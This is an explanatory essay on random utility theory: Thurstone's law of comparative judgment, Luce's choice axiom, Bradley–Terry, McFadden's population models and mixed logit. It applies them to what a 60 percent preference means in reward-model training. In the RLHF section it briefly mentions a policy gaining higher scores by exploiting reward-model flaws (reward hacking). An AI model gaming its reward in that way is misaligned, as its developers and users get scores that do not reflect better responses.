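# Random utility theory and what a sixty percent preference probability means

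## What can a sixty percent preference mean?

Random utility theory is a family of mathematical models of choice. The models all assume that each option has a value to the chooser, called its utility, which varies by chance from one moment to the next, and that the chooser takes whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. The theory began in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities such as weight and brightness, and economists later extended it to markets and whole populations. AI companies now use one of the models when they train a system on people's comparisons of its responses.

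The data for such models are preference probabilities. Each is the share of comparisons in which people choose one option over another. The comparisons may come from one person on many occasions or from many people on one occasion, so a preference probability of 60 percent can reflect quite different facts about the people choosing.

### One hundred comparisons

Suppose a hundred people ask an AI system which of two health insurance plans to buy, and all of them see the same two responses. Response A recommends a plan with a low monthly premium and a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer pays anything). Response B recommends a plan with a high premium and a low deductible. Each person chooses between the responses once. Sixty choose A and forty choose B.

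This result could come from a hundred healthy adults who would each be $1,000 a year better off with the plan in A. But the responses are long and the arithmetic is awkward, so each person would pick A only 60 percent of the time if shown the pair repeatedly. Sixty is then the average number who pick A, and another round with the same people could easily give 54 or 66.

The group could instead consist of sixty people who rarely see a doctor and forty who have a chronic illness. A's plan saves each of the sixty $1,000, and B's plan saves each of the forty $1,000. They all understand the figures. If asked again, each person would give the same answer, and the count would again be exactly sixty.

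Finally, take a hundred people whose medical bills fall close to the point where the two plans cost the same. A's plan saves each of them $10. They are careful with numbers but can barely detect a difference that small, and each of them chooses A 60 percent of the time.

Economists know that the same overall share can come from different patterns of individual choice. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that when A is chosen 60 percent of the time, everyone may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60 percent of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Si also gives insurance plans as an example of options that are hard to compare even when one is clearly better, so mistakes may cost people much more than a near-even split suggests. *Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates the limits of overall shares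 with two shops. An economist may know how many customers bought Italian wine in one and how many bought French cheese in the other, without knowing whether they were the same people.

### Whose answers vary, and how much the choice matters

For each person, the value gap is the difference between the two options' average utilities, and the noise scale is the size of the chance variation in utility. Among the healthy adults, the value gap is $1,000, and the noise scale is large because a reader may badly overrate or underrate either plan on any given occasion. These errors cancel out over many occasions, so the average utilities still differ by $1,000.

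The people near the break-even point have a value gap a hundred times smaller, but their noise scale is also a hundred times smaller. They still pick A 60 percent of the time because the share depends only on the size of the gap relative to the noise, a relationship formalized in the models of Thurstone and Luce. If they were as error-prone as the healthy adults, they would pick A about 50.1 percent of the time.

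In the divided group there is no noise, but the value gap differs between people. Sixty people value A at $1,000 more than B, and forty value B at $1,000 more than A. The average gap is $200 in favour of A, although nobody in the group has that gap. Many economists use random utility models for groups of this kind. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) explains that the randomness in such a model comes from drawing a person at random from society, and that each member of that society can be perfectly consistent.

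Two of the three readings of 60 percent concern whose answers vary, and the third concerns how much the choice matters to the person making it. Individual inconsistency means that the same person would choose differently if shown the same pair again. Population heterogeneity means that different people hold different, stable preferences over the pair. A close call means that the options differ little in value to the person choosing, whatever makes the answers vary.

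The readings overlap because they answer separate questions. The people near the break-even point face a close call and answer inconsistently. A close call can also occur with stable disagreement. For example, sixty people might each save $10 with A, forty might each save $10 with B, and all hundred might notice the difference every time.

Both sources of variation can also be present in one group. Apesteguia and Ballester (2022), in *A measure of behavioral heterogeneity*, construct three populations that all choose an option x five times in eight. In the first, everybody chooses x with probability 5/8. In the second, five eighths of the people always choose x and the others never do. The last population combines the two sources, because one third of its members choose x with probability 3/8 and two thirds with probability 3/4, which averages 5/8. The chance that two randomly drawn members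 choose differently is 15/32, or about 47 percent, in all three populations. Similarly, a group of forty people who always pick A, twenty who always pick B and forty who toss a coin will, on average, pick A sixty times in a hundred.

People can be very inconsistent when they judge AI responses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale on three occasions. They were looking for inconsistent ratings, so the case shows how much one person's answers can vary but is little evidence of how often they do. It also raises a problem for describing preferences as value gaps. Someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this reading is often correct.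 But a person who has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it can also make variable choices, and a random utility model does not distinguish the two cases. Having no settled ranking of two options is indecisiveness, which differs from valuing them equally.

### From comparisons to a reward model and a policy

AI companies collect comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They pay or ask people, called annotators, to read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One response gave only the name Jacob Zuma; the preferred one named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. To build the reward model,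 engineers often take an existing language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding five points to every score would not change any of the probabilities. Annotators can judge only a tiny part of all possible pairs, and almost never a hundred times each, so the reward model has to extend what it learned to responses that nobody has compared.

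The scores are then used to train the policy, which is the probability the AI system gives each possible response. The system produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may get higher scores through flaws in the reward model without giving better responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability. For example, assume that A and B are the only possible responses, that the starting model produces them equally often, and that the reward model has learned the 60 percent preference for A exactly.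 By the formula in their survey, the policy gives A 60 percent of the time when the penalty has a weight of one, and about 98 percent of the time when the weight is one tenth.

### Uncertainty from too little data

A reward model may also predict 60 percent for a pair because it was trained on too little relevant data to make a firmer prediction. This uncertainty would exist even if all annotators agreed and never changed their minds. Simple counts have the same problem when the sample is small. If six of ten comparisons favour A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 31 to 83 percent. With sixty of a hundred, it narrows to between 50 and 69 percent, and with 6,000 of 10,000, to between 59 and 61. More comparisons of this kind make the estimate more precise, but they don't show whether the split comes from annotators disagreeing with each other or changing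 their own minds.

Uncertainty from limited data is called epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring it in reward models, notes that the standard reward model gives one score per response and so doesn't measure this uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several reward models on the same task and see how much their scores differ. That spread can be used to put bounds on a prediction of 60 percent, and a prediction of "between 58 and 62" should be handled differently from "between 30 and 85".

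*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures divergence between models separately from variability among human annotations, which it calls "preference uncertainty". This is useful because it distinguishes a lack of data from variation in people's answers. But it does not distinguish between kinds of variation. A hundred people who each waver between two options can produce the same spread of answers as a group in which sixty percent always prefer one option and forty percent always prefer the other.

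### What is at stake under each reading

Suppose the AI system advises another hundred people just like the first hundred, and each person buys the plan in the response they end up with. The table gives the group's total expected loss compared with everyone getting the plan that is better for them.

| Who the hundred people are | All get A | All get B | Each gets A with 60 percent probability | Each sees both and picks once |
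|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better for everyone by $1,000; answers are inconsistent | $0 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| A is better for sixty and B for forty, by $1,000 each; answers are stable | $40,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| A is better for everyone by $10; answers are inconsistent | $0 | $1,000 | $400 | $400 |

Letting people choose for themselves eliminates the loss in the divided group. Among the healthy adults it does no better than assigning plans with a weighted coin, since they misjudge the plans 40 percent of the time. For people near the break-even point, even the worst arrangement costs $10 per person, so the minute spent on a clarifying question might be worth more to them than the right answer. Giving everyone A looks safe in two of the rows, but in the other it puts the entire loss on the forty people with a chronic illness. The totals also assume that $1,000 lost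 by one person counts the same as $1,000 lost by another, which many people would dispute.

The same difference affects how researchers judge welfare and how they treat training data. Apesteguia and Ballester consider the classical tools of welfare economics suitable when choices vary mainly because people differ. They use behavioural welfare analysis when individuals are inconsistent, since it deals with people whose choices are an unreliable guide to their interests. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers exclude or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, and keep genuine disagreements as training signal, using methods that can represent more than one point of view. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard practice of treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a single truth. That assumption fits the healthy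 adults and the people near the break-even point reasonably well, but it is false for the sixty and the forty.

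## How do Thurstone's and Luce's models turn sixty percent into a difference in value?

Psychologists first turned percentages into differences by studying weights, lights and sounds, which they could also measure physically. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in a weight that people notice is roughly a fixed fraction of that weight. Someone who needs ten extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams needs about twenty to notice a change from 200. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, later proposed that the strength of a sensation, S, grows with the logarithm of the physical magnitude, R, so that S = K log R, where K is a constant. Each ten percent increase in weight then feels like a step of the same size.

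A person who compares the same two cylinders many times will call the heavier one heavier on most trials and lighter on others, so there is no sharp threshold at which a difference becomes noticeable. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone therefore defined a "just noticeable difference" as an increase that a person judges correctly in 75 percent of attempts, with "higher" and "lower" as the only permitted answers.

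Suppose someone correctly picks the heavier weight 75 percent of the time when comparing 110 grams with 100. If Fechner's law holds and the person's errors follow a normal distribution of constant width, the same person will be right 60 percent of the time at about 103.6 grams, 90 percent at 120 and 99 percent at 139. An experimenter who knows this curve can infer from 60 percent accuracy that the weights differ by about 3.6 grams, and can check the answer on a balance. Thurstone wanted a method that would also work for things no balance can measure, such as the quality of handwriting or the helpfulness of advice.

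### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone assumed that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next. He called the impression on a given occasion a discriminal process. An object's impressions spread around the most common one, which gives the object its scale value, and their standard deviation is its discriminal dispersion. In random utility models, the scale value is the average utility and the dispersion is the noise scale.

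When a person compares A with B, each option produces an impression, and the person picks the option with the higher one. If both impressions vary normally, so does the difference between them, A's minus B's. The mean of this difference is the value gap, S(A) − S(B), and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB, where σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two impressions and r is their correlation. The person picks A whenever the difference is above zero, so the probability of preferring A is the area under the bell curve above zero.

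A table of the normal distribution converts that share into a normal score, x, which is the number of standard deviations between zero and the average difference. Multiplying x by the standard deviation of the difference gives the gap:

S(A) − S(B) = x · √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

This is the law of comparative judgment. In his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone meant it for a single observer who judges each pair many times, but he also allowed its use with a group.

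The correlation r between the two impressions can change the implied gap considerably. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both of two handwriting specimens. The impressions then rise and fall together, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually good impression of one specimen can make the other look worse. If both dispersions equal one, a preference probability of 60 percent implies a gap of 0.253 when r is 0.5, 0.358 when r is zero and 0.439 when r is −0.5.

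Unequal dispersions cause a similar problem. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens of increasing quality, A, B and C, each with a dispersion one and a half times the previous one's. He placed B above A by the size of A's dispersion, and C above B by the size of B's dispersion. The gap between B and C is then 50 percent larger than the gap between A and B, but judges would prefer the better specimen 71 percent of the time in both comparisons.

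The dispersions can also change while the gap stays the same. Thurstone thought that two lights probably look about as bright to a practised observer as to a beginner, but that the practised observer's impressions fluctuate less. If practice halved both dispersions, a beginner's 60 percent would rise to 69 percent.

A single percentage is not enough to determine the scale values, the dispersions and the correlation. Even if the correlation is zero and the researcher sets A's scale value to zero and its dispersion to one, there is one equation with two unknowns, B's scale value and dispersion. Adding objects helps because each pair gives an equation, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of objects. Four objects give six pairs and six unknowns, and Thurstone thought four was the smallest number for which the problem could be solved without further assumptions about the dispersions.

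### Case V

Thurstone described five versions of his law, with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all the dispersions are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated. The square root then reduces to √2 times the common dispersion, so the gap, measured in dispersions, is 1.414 times the normal score. For 60 percent, the normal score is 0.253 and the gap is 0.358 dispersions. If a reader's impressions of two responses each had a standard deviation of ten points on a hundred-point scale, a 60 percent preference would mean that their averages differed by about 3.6 points.

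Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with moderately unequal dispersions to be more useful. He spaced the psychological scale so that impressions would be normally distributed on it, and called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The construction can still be tested, because the spacing that makes one object's impressions normal must also make its neighbours' impressions normal. In most of Thurstone's experiments the distributions were reasonably close to normal, but the normal curve did not fit for certain stimuli.

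### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at a similar scale in 1959 without assuming any fluctuating impressions. His choice axiom concerns what happens to people's choices when a menu gets smaller. If T is the full menu and S is a smaller menu taken from it, then for any option x in S:

P(x from S) = P(x from T) / P(any member of S from T)

Luce's choice axiom implies that removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose that people offered three responses choose A 45 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 25 percent. If C is removed, the axiom implies that they choose A with probability 45/75, or 60 percent, which keeps the odds of A over B at 1.5.

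The ratio rule follows almost immediately. Give each option a strength, v, equal to its share of choices from the full menu, so that A has 45, B has 30 and C has 25. According to the axiom, an option's probability on any smaller menu is its own strength divided by the total strength of the options on that menu. With two options this becomes:

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

Multiplying all the strengths in Luce's model by the same number changes none of the probabilities, so only the ratios between strengths are meaningful. A 60 percent probability of preferring A to B corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If u is the natural logarithm of an option's strength, the difference u(A) − u(B) is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405.

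### From Gumbel noise to Bradley–Terry

Luce's rule also follows from a random utility model if the noise has a Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution, for which the chance that the noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this discovery to the psychologists Holman and Marley. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the high side, and statisticians use it to describe the largest of many random quantities, such as the worst flood in a century.

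Yellott's proof can be pictured with alarm clocks. Each option has a clock that rings at random, at a constant rate equal to the option's strength, and the option whose clock rings first is chosen. If A's rate is three and B's is two, A's clock is one and a half times as likely to ring in any short interval, so A is chosen 60 percent of the time. The chosen option has the shortest waiting time, and therefore the highest value of minus the logarithm of waiting time. That value equals u, the logarithm of the option's strength, plus a random term with a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the option with the highest u plus Gumbel noise therefore gives Luce's probabilities exactly, for any number of options.

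With two options, all that matters is the difference between two Gumbel terms, which has a logistic distribution. The result is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace this formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and called the strengths "playing strengths". Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. In a reward model, u is the score the model gives a response to a particular prompt. The formula reduces the number of quantities to learn. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but Bradley–Terry describes them all with 99 free numbers.

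The table compares the gap under Case V, in dispersions, with the gap under Bradley–Terry, in log odds.

| Preference probability | Case V gap | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.358 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 75% | 0.954 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 90% | 1.812 | 9 | 2.197 |
| 99% | 3.290 | 99 | 4.595 |

The two columns of gaps use different units. The standard Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a log-odds gap of 0.405 is 0.316 standard deviations of each option's noise. With normal noise, the same 60 percent gives a gap of 0.358 standard deviations. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the assumed noise distribution, which pairwise comparisons can barely test. Yellott showed that several noise distributions reproduce Luce's probabilities exactly when people choose between two options, but only the Gumbel distribution does so when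 they also choose among three.

### The chain test

In a model that converts percentages to differences in value, the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose a person prefers A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time. Under Luce's rule the odds multiply, so the odds of choosing A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the person should choose A over C 69.2 percent of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V the normal scores add to 0.507, which gives 69.4 percent.

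An experimenter would need more than 350,000 comparisons of A with C to put those two predictions two standard errors apart, even if the other two percentages were known exactly. Yellott also discusses a model by Dawkins in which a choice depends on whether a fluctuating level of excitation passes each option's threshold. Dawkins's model predicts 68 percent, and all three models fit his comparison data very well. Stronger preferences make the models easier to tell apart. If both links in the chain are at 90 percent, Case V predicts that the person will choose C over A about once in 190 comparisons, and Luce's rule predicts about once in 82.

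The test is much better at detecting when the assumptions shared by the two models fail. If B is an ambiguous response whose dispersion is three times as large as those of A and C, A can still beat B, and B can still beat C, 60 percent of the time. But because B is so noisy, those percentages reflect larger differences in value, and A beats C 87 percent of the time. If people's impressions of B hardly fluctuate, A beats C about 64 percent of the time. A result below 60 percent would rule out a wider class of models that Fang and colleagues describe, in which the probability always rises with the difference between two scores. If C beat A more than half the time, the preferences would form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

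### Near-duplicate options

Yellott gives an appealing reason for accepting Luce's rule. If someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. Under Case V, the best-liked drink would be chosen more often as the number of servings grew.

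Luce's axiom gives an implausible prediction when only one option has a copy. Blavatskyy (2023) summarizes this criticism, which the economist Gerard Debreu made in 1960 and which is now known as the red-bus blue-bus example. A traveller can go by car or by blue bus. If an otherwise identical red bus is added, it should take half of the blue bus's share and none of the car's. But Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay the same, so the red bus has to take passengers from both.

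The same happens with the two insurance responses if we add a third that repeats B with a few words changed. Readers who preferred A should still prefer it, and the other 40 percent should divide between the two versions of B. But at 60 percent, A's strength is 1.5 times B's, so under Luce's rule A's share falls to 1.5/(1.5 + 1 + 1), or 43 percent. With ten versions of B, it falls to 13 percent.

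Adding a copy of B lowers A's share because the noise is independent, and the Gumbel shape is not essential. In the race between clocks, each copy of B has its own clock, which gives B another chance to win. The copies also fluctuate independently under Case V, where adding one copy of B reduces A's share from 60 percent to about 44 percent. Thurstone's general law allows impressions to be correlated, which could prevent the drop. If the impressions of the two copies of B always rise and fall together, the second copy adds no extra chance of beating A, and A keeps its 60 percent.

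Near-duplicates can also cause errors when people compare only two responses at a time. Suppose that B contains a spelling mistake and B′ is the same response with the mistake corrected. Readers choose B′ over B 95 percent of the time because nothing else differs, but the correction barely affects their choice between insurance plans, so they choose B′ over A only 41 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds of 19 to one for B′ over B by the odds of two to three for B over A, and so predicts that B′ beats A 93 percent of the time.

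### Are the gaps really differences in value?

Thurstone and Luce each committed themselves to a particular curve between gaps and percentages. Debreu had earlier looked for conditions under which choices could be described by differences in utility without choosing the curve in advance. He published them as *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* in 1958, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate them. The aim is to find utilities such that P(a over b) is at least as large as P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). Every probability has to lie strictly between zero and one, and the two probabilities for a pair have to add up to one. Debreu's three conditions are then:

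- If b beats a with probability at least q, and c beats a with probability at most q, some option d beats a with probability exactly q. The set of options therefore has no gaps.
- If P(a over b) is at least P(c over d), then P(a over c) is at least P(b over d). Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition.
- P(x over z) depends continuously on P(x over y) and P(y over z).

The quadruple condition applies a rule of algebra to choices. If u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). The corrected response, B′, breaks this condition. Readers prefer B′ to B more often than they prefer A to B, so B′ should do at least as well against A as B does against itself, which is 50 percent by convention. But readers prefer B′ to A only 41 percent of the time, so no curve of any shape can turn these three percentages into differences between scores.

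When choices satisfy the conditions, the utilities are fixed except for the zero point and the unit, as temperatures are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The chain can then be used to measure the curve. If A beats B and B beats C at 60 percent, the two gaps are equal. If A beat C at 75 percent, both Case V and Bradley–Terry would be wrong, but Debreu's scale could still exist. On that scale, 75 percent would correspond to a gap twice as large as 60 percent does.

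Davidson and Marschak saw that this approach fails when people always choose the same option. Anyone would always take six cents over five, and a fortune over nothing. If equal percentages meant equal gaps in value, the extra cent would be worth as much as the fortune, which they called "intuitively absurd". Such choices need separate treatment, but Davidson and Marschak had not worked out how to change the conditions to allow for them.

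A deeper objection comes from ordinalism, the view in economics that utility numbers show only the order of a person's preferences. An ordinalist can accept all of Debreu's mathematics and reply that the scale is just a compact summary of how often people choose things. Luce's two scales support this reply. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4. A is ahead of B by three and B is ahead of C by two on the strength scale, but both gaps are 0.405 on the logarithmic scale. The two scales describe the same choices, one with ratios and the other with differences, so we cannot tell from the choices whether moving from C to B is as much of an improvement as moving from B to A.

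According to Baccelli, the claim that utility differences need some other foundation has gone largely unchallenged. On this view, a theory must either assume the differences from the start or derive them from a richer kind of decision, such as choice under risk or over time. In *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine a position between this view and a purely psychological notion of utility. They attribute it to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, for whom utility functions represent differences in preference but still have an empirical connection to choices.

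Davidson and Marschak proposed one such connection, using bets. If a wager that gives A or C with equal chances has a utility halfway between theirs, a person should choose A over the wager as often as the wager over C. Under Luce's rule, both probabilities will be 60 percent if the person values bets on the logarithmic scale. If the person values bets by their average strength instead, the wager has a strength of 6.5, and the probabilities will be 58 and 62 percent. Data on bets can therefore favour one scale over the other, which comparisons of A, B and C alone cannot do. Even with such data, the unit need not be the same for everyone, because a gap of 0.405 is relative to one person's noise.

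## How did a theory of one person's judgments become a theory of populations?

For matters of taste or opinion, it is usually easier to ask two hundred people once than one person two hundred times. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment allowed for both. In Case I, a single observer compares every pair many times. In Case II, each judge in a group compares every pair once, so the percentage is a share of judges rather than occasions.

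The equation stays the same, but the normal curve becomes harder to justify. Thurstone had spaced his scale to make one observer's impressions normal, but for a group, normality is an assumption that may be false. He thought it probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition. He accepted it for practical purposes, provided that the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. If half the judges love ornate capitals and half detest them, their impressions of an ornate specimen will form two humps with almost none in between. The law would still convert the percentage into a gap between two specimens, but that gap would not describe either half of the group.

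### The nationality study of 1928

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone tried the law on a group whose preferences might well be divided. He gave 239 University of Chicago undergraduates a list of 21 nationalities and ethnic groups in all 210 possible pairs. The students underlined the one in each pair they would rather associate with, and guessed if they could not decide. Thurstone deliberately kept the group mixed. At least 40 percent of the students' parents and grandparents were born abroad, and 64 percent of the students were Protestant, 15 percent Jewish and 10 percent Catholic.

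He used Case V, which assumes equal and uncorrelated dispersions, so 20 distances on a scale had to account for 210 percentages. He estimated the distances, calculated the percentages they predicted, and compared these with the students' answers. The average difference was three percentage points. Case V summarized the group's choices well, but it would have done so whether each student wavered around the same scale values or each had fixed opinions, with those opinions normally distributed across the university.

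The misfit was largest, at 0.06, for the pairs that included Jews. Thurstone noted that some of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the others. He suspected that attitudes "might even be bimodal", with two humps, but added that a single hump with an unusually large dispersion would also produce a misfit.

Thurstone also wanted to use the scale to measure tolerance. The students' scale values covered a range of nearly six dispersions. He argued that a group with a range of only three would be more tolerant, because internationally minded people would split more evenly on each pair. But a polarized group can also split evenly. Suppose half the students hold one strict ranking of the 21 nationalities and the other half hold the reverse. Every pair then splits fifty-fifty, all 21 scale values coincide, and Case V fits perfectly. By Thurstone's measure this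 group is as tolerant as possible, although everyone in it has a firm preference in every pair.

Thurstone did say that a group should be fairly homogeneous before anyone draws conclusions about its preferences, which would exclude this case. Economists who study markets often interpret an even split in the opposite way from Thurstone. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) treats a share of one half as the point at which consumers agree least about two products.

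The 1928 study could have shown how often individual students changed their minds. Thurstone printed 21 of the pairs twice, scattered through the form so that students would be unlikely to remember their first answers. He wanted to know how accurate the group percentages were, and reported that they changed by 0.019 on average, or about two percentage points. He did not report retest agreement, the share of repeated comparisons in which the same person gives the same answer both times.

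In a group of 239, two points is a net change of about five people. Only five students may have switched, all from A to B, or fifty may have switched from A to B while forty-five switched from B to A. If students switched independently of one another, movements of this size would be typical when about 14 percent of them changed their answer. For a pair that split 60 to 40, this would mean that most students had settled preferences, because 48 percent would switch if every student had the same 60 percent chance of choosing the more popular option each time. For a pair that split 93 to 7, a shared 93 percent chance would be enough to make almost 14 percent switch.

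### Marschak, McFadden and the population of choosers

Economists were late to study both kinds of variation. Daniel McFadden (2000) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that economists before the 1960s usually treated a market as a scaled-up version of one representative consumer. They attributed departures from the theory to measurement error. Marschak introduced Thurstone's and Luce's results to economics in 1960. With H. D. Block, he proved that every version of Luce's model follows from some random utility model. But Block and Marschak were still thinking of one person making the same choice repeatedly.

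But their mathematics also suited a population. There are six ways to rank three options, and Block and Marschak looked for conditions under which a set of choice percentages could come from some mixture of the rankings. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, treats the mixture as the proportion of people who hold each ranking. Suppose that each person always follows one ranking, and that 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent B over C, and 60 percent A over C. Perhaps 60 percent of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them C, B, A. The same percentages would also arise if 20 percent of people held each of the five rankings other than C, B, A.

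Some combinations of percentages are impossible in any such population. A consistent person can hold at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the shares of people who hold each one cannot add up to more than 200 percent. They reach this limit if a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

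McFadden began working on such choices in the mid-1960s. He later explained in Access Magazine that when tastes differ, self-interest leads some people to one option and some to another, with a tipping point in between. If a train saves commuters 20 minutes and costs $4 more than the bus, anyone who values an hour at more than $12 should take the train. If 60 percent of commuters value their time that highly, the train's share will be 60 percent every day. If the extra cost rises to $5, the tipping point moves to $15 an hour, and the train loses only the commuters who value an hour at between $12 and $15.

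In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden connected this picture to Thurstone's. In one model, a person draws a new utility function at random before every choice and then takes the best option. In the other, a researcher draws people at random from a population, each with a fixed utility function, and offers each of them one choice. The two models give the same percentages, and McFadden called them "formally equivalent". Economists could therefore use Thurstone's mathematics and still assume that every consumer was rational in the classical sense. The equivalence holds only if each person chooses once, because a second choice could show whether their utilities had changed.

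Economists still use one formula for both populations and individuals. The economists He and Natenzon apply theirs to car sales, where the probability is a market share, and to an experiment in which people compared the sizes of rectangles, where it reflects errors of judgment. The formula divides the difference in utility by a measure of how different the options are. For cars, a large divisor means that buyers' tastes differ widely; for one person, it means that the trade-off is hard to assess.

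McFadden tested his approach on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. Before it opened, his team surveyed travellers and predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. They had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would go by bus.

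### What the researcher cannot see

Choices can look random for reasons other than differences in taste. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski set out a more general view, in which each person knows what the options are worth to them and chooses the best one. The researcher can calculate part of each option's utility from recorded facts, such as the fare and the length of the journey. The person knows the rest, usually written ε, but the researcher does not.

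Suppose that 60 percent of commuters with the same fares and journey times take the train. The researcher then learns that 40 percent of these commuters collect a child on the way home. Only 15 percent of those who collect a child take the train, compared with 90 percent of the others. The average is still 60 percent, but whether a commuter collects a child explains most of the variation that had looked like chance. On Manski's view, a preference probability depends on what the researcher knows about the people in the sample, so better data can change it without any change in behaviour.

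The remainder may also include the researcher's mistakes. Researchers have often calculated journey times from traffic models and assumed that commuters expected the same times. Manski later questioned this practice, since a commuter may know about a slow junction that the model leaves out, or may be unsure how long the trip will take. Wrong assumptions about expected times can lead to wrong estimates of how much people care about time.

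The population view still allows for variation within a person. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of the evidence, treats unobserved differences between people as only one component of the random term. The term's variance probably also differs between people, and within one person over time.

### Mixed logit

Economists use the name "logit" for Luce's model when the options' scores depend on measured features such as price. An ordinary logit gives each feature the same weight for everybody. In a mixed logit the weights vary from person to person, and each person's choices can still vary as well. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define the probability of choosing option i as an average of individual probabilities:

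P(i) = ∫ L(i; a) dG(a), where L(i; a) = e^(xᵢ·a) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ·a)

Here xᵢ is the list of option i's features and a is the list of weights that one person gives them. L is the probability that a person with those weights chooses i, and G describes how the weights are distributed in the population. With two options, L is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the gap between the options can differ from person to person. If the population consists of a few groups whose members have the same weights, the integral becomes a weighted sum, and the model is called a latent class model.

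According to *Mixed Logit* (Train 2012), the model was apparently first applied in two 1980 studies of demand for cars. They used market shares instead of individual customers' choices, so they had to calculate the integral only once for the whole market. The model became widely usable once computers were fast enough to approximate the integral by simulation. A program draws many sets of weights from G, calculates L for each and takes the average.

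The insurance responses show how much an average can conceal. Suppose that 60 percent of people have a log-odds gap of +3 in favour of A, and 40 percent have a gap of −3. Each person in the larger group chooses A 95.3 percent of the time, and each person in the smaller group does so 4.7 percent of the time. The pooled share is:

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.591

Fitting a single Bradley–Terry gap to this 59 percent gives 0.37. Everyone in the population has a gap about eight times as large, and for 40 percent of them it favors the other option. The fitted gap is also smaller than the average of the individual gaps, which is 0.6 and would imply a share of 65 percent. The two differ because pooling averages the probabilities, which hardly change when an already large gap grows. A reward model that learns one score per response from many annotators' pooled comparisons has the same problem.

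The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger preferences.

| Gap in the larger group | Gap in the smaller group | Pooled share for A | Single gap fitted to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 54.6% | 0.19 |
| +3 | −3 | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| +10 | −10 | 60.0% | 0.41 |

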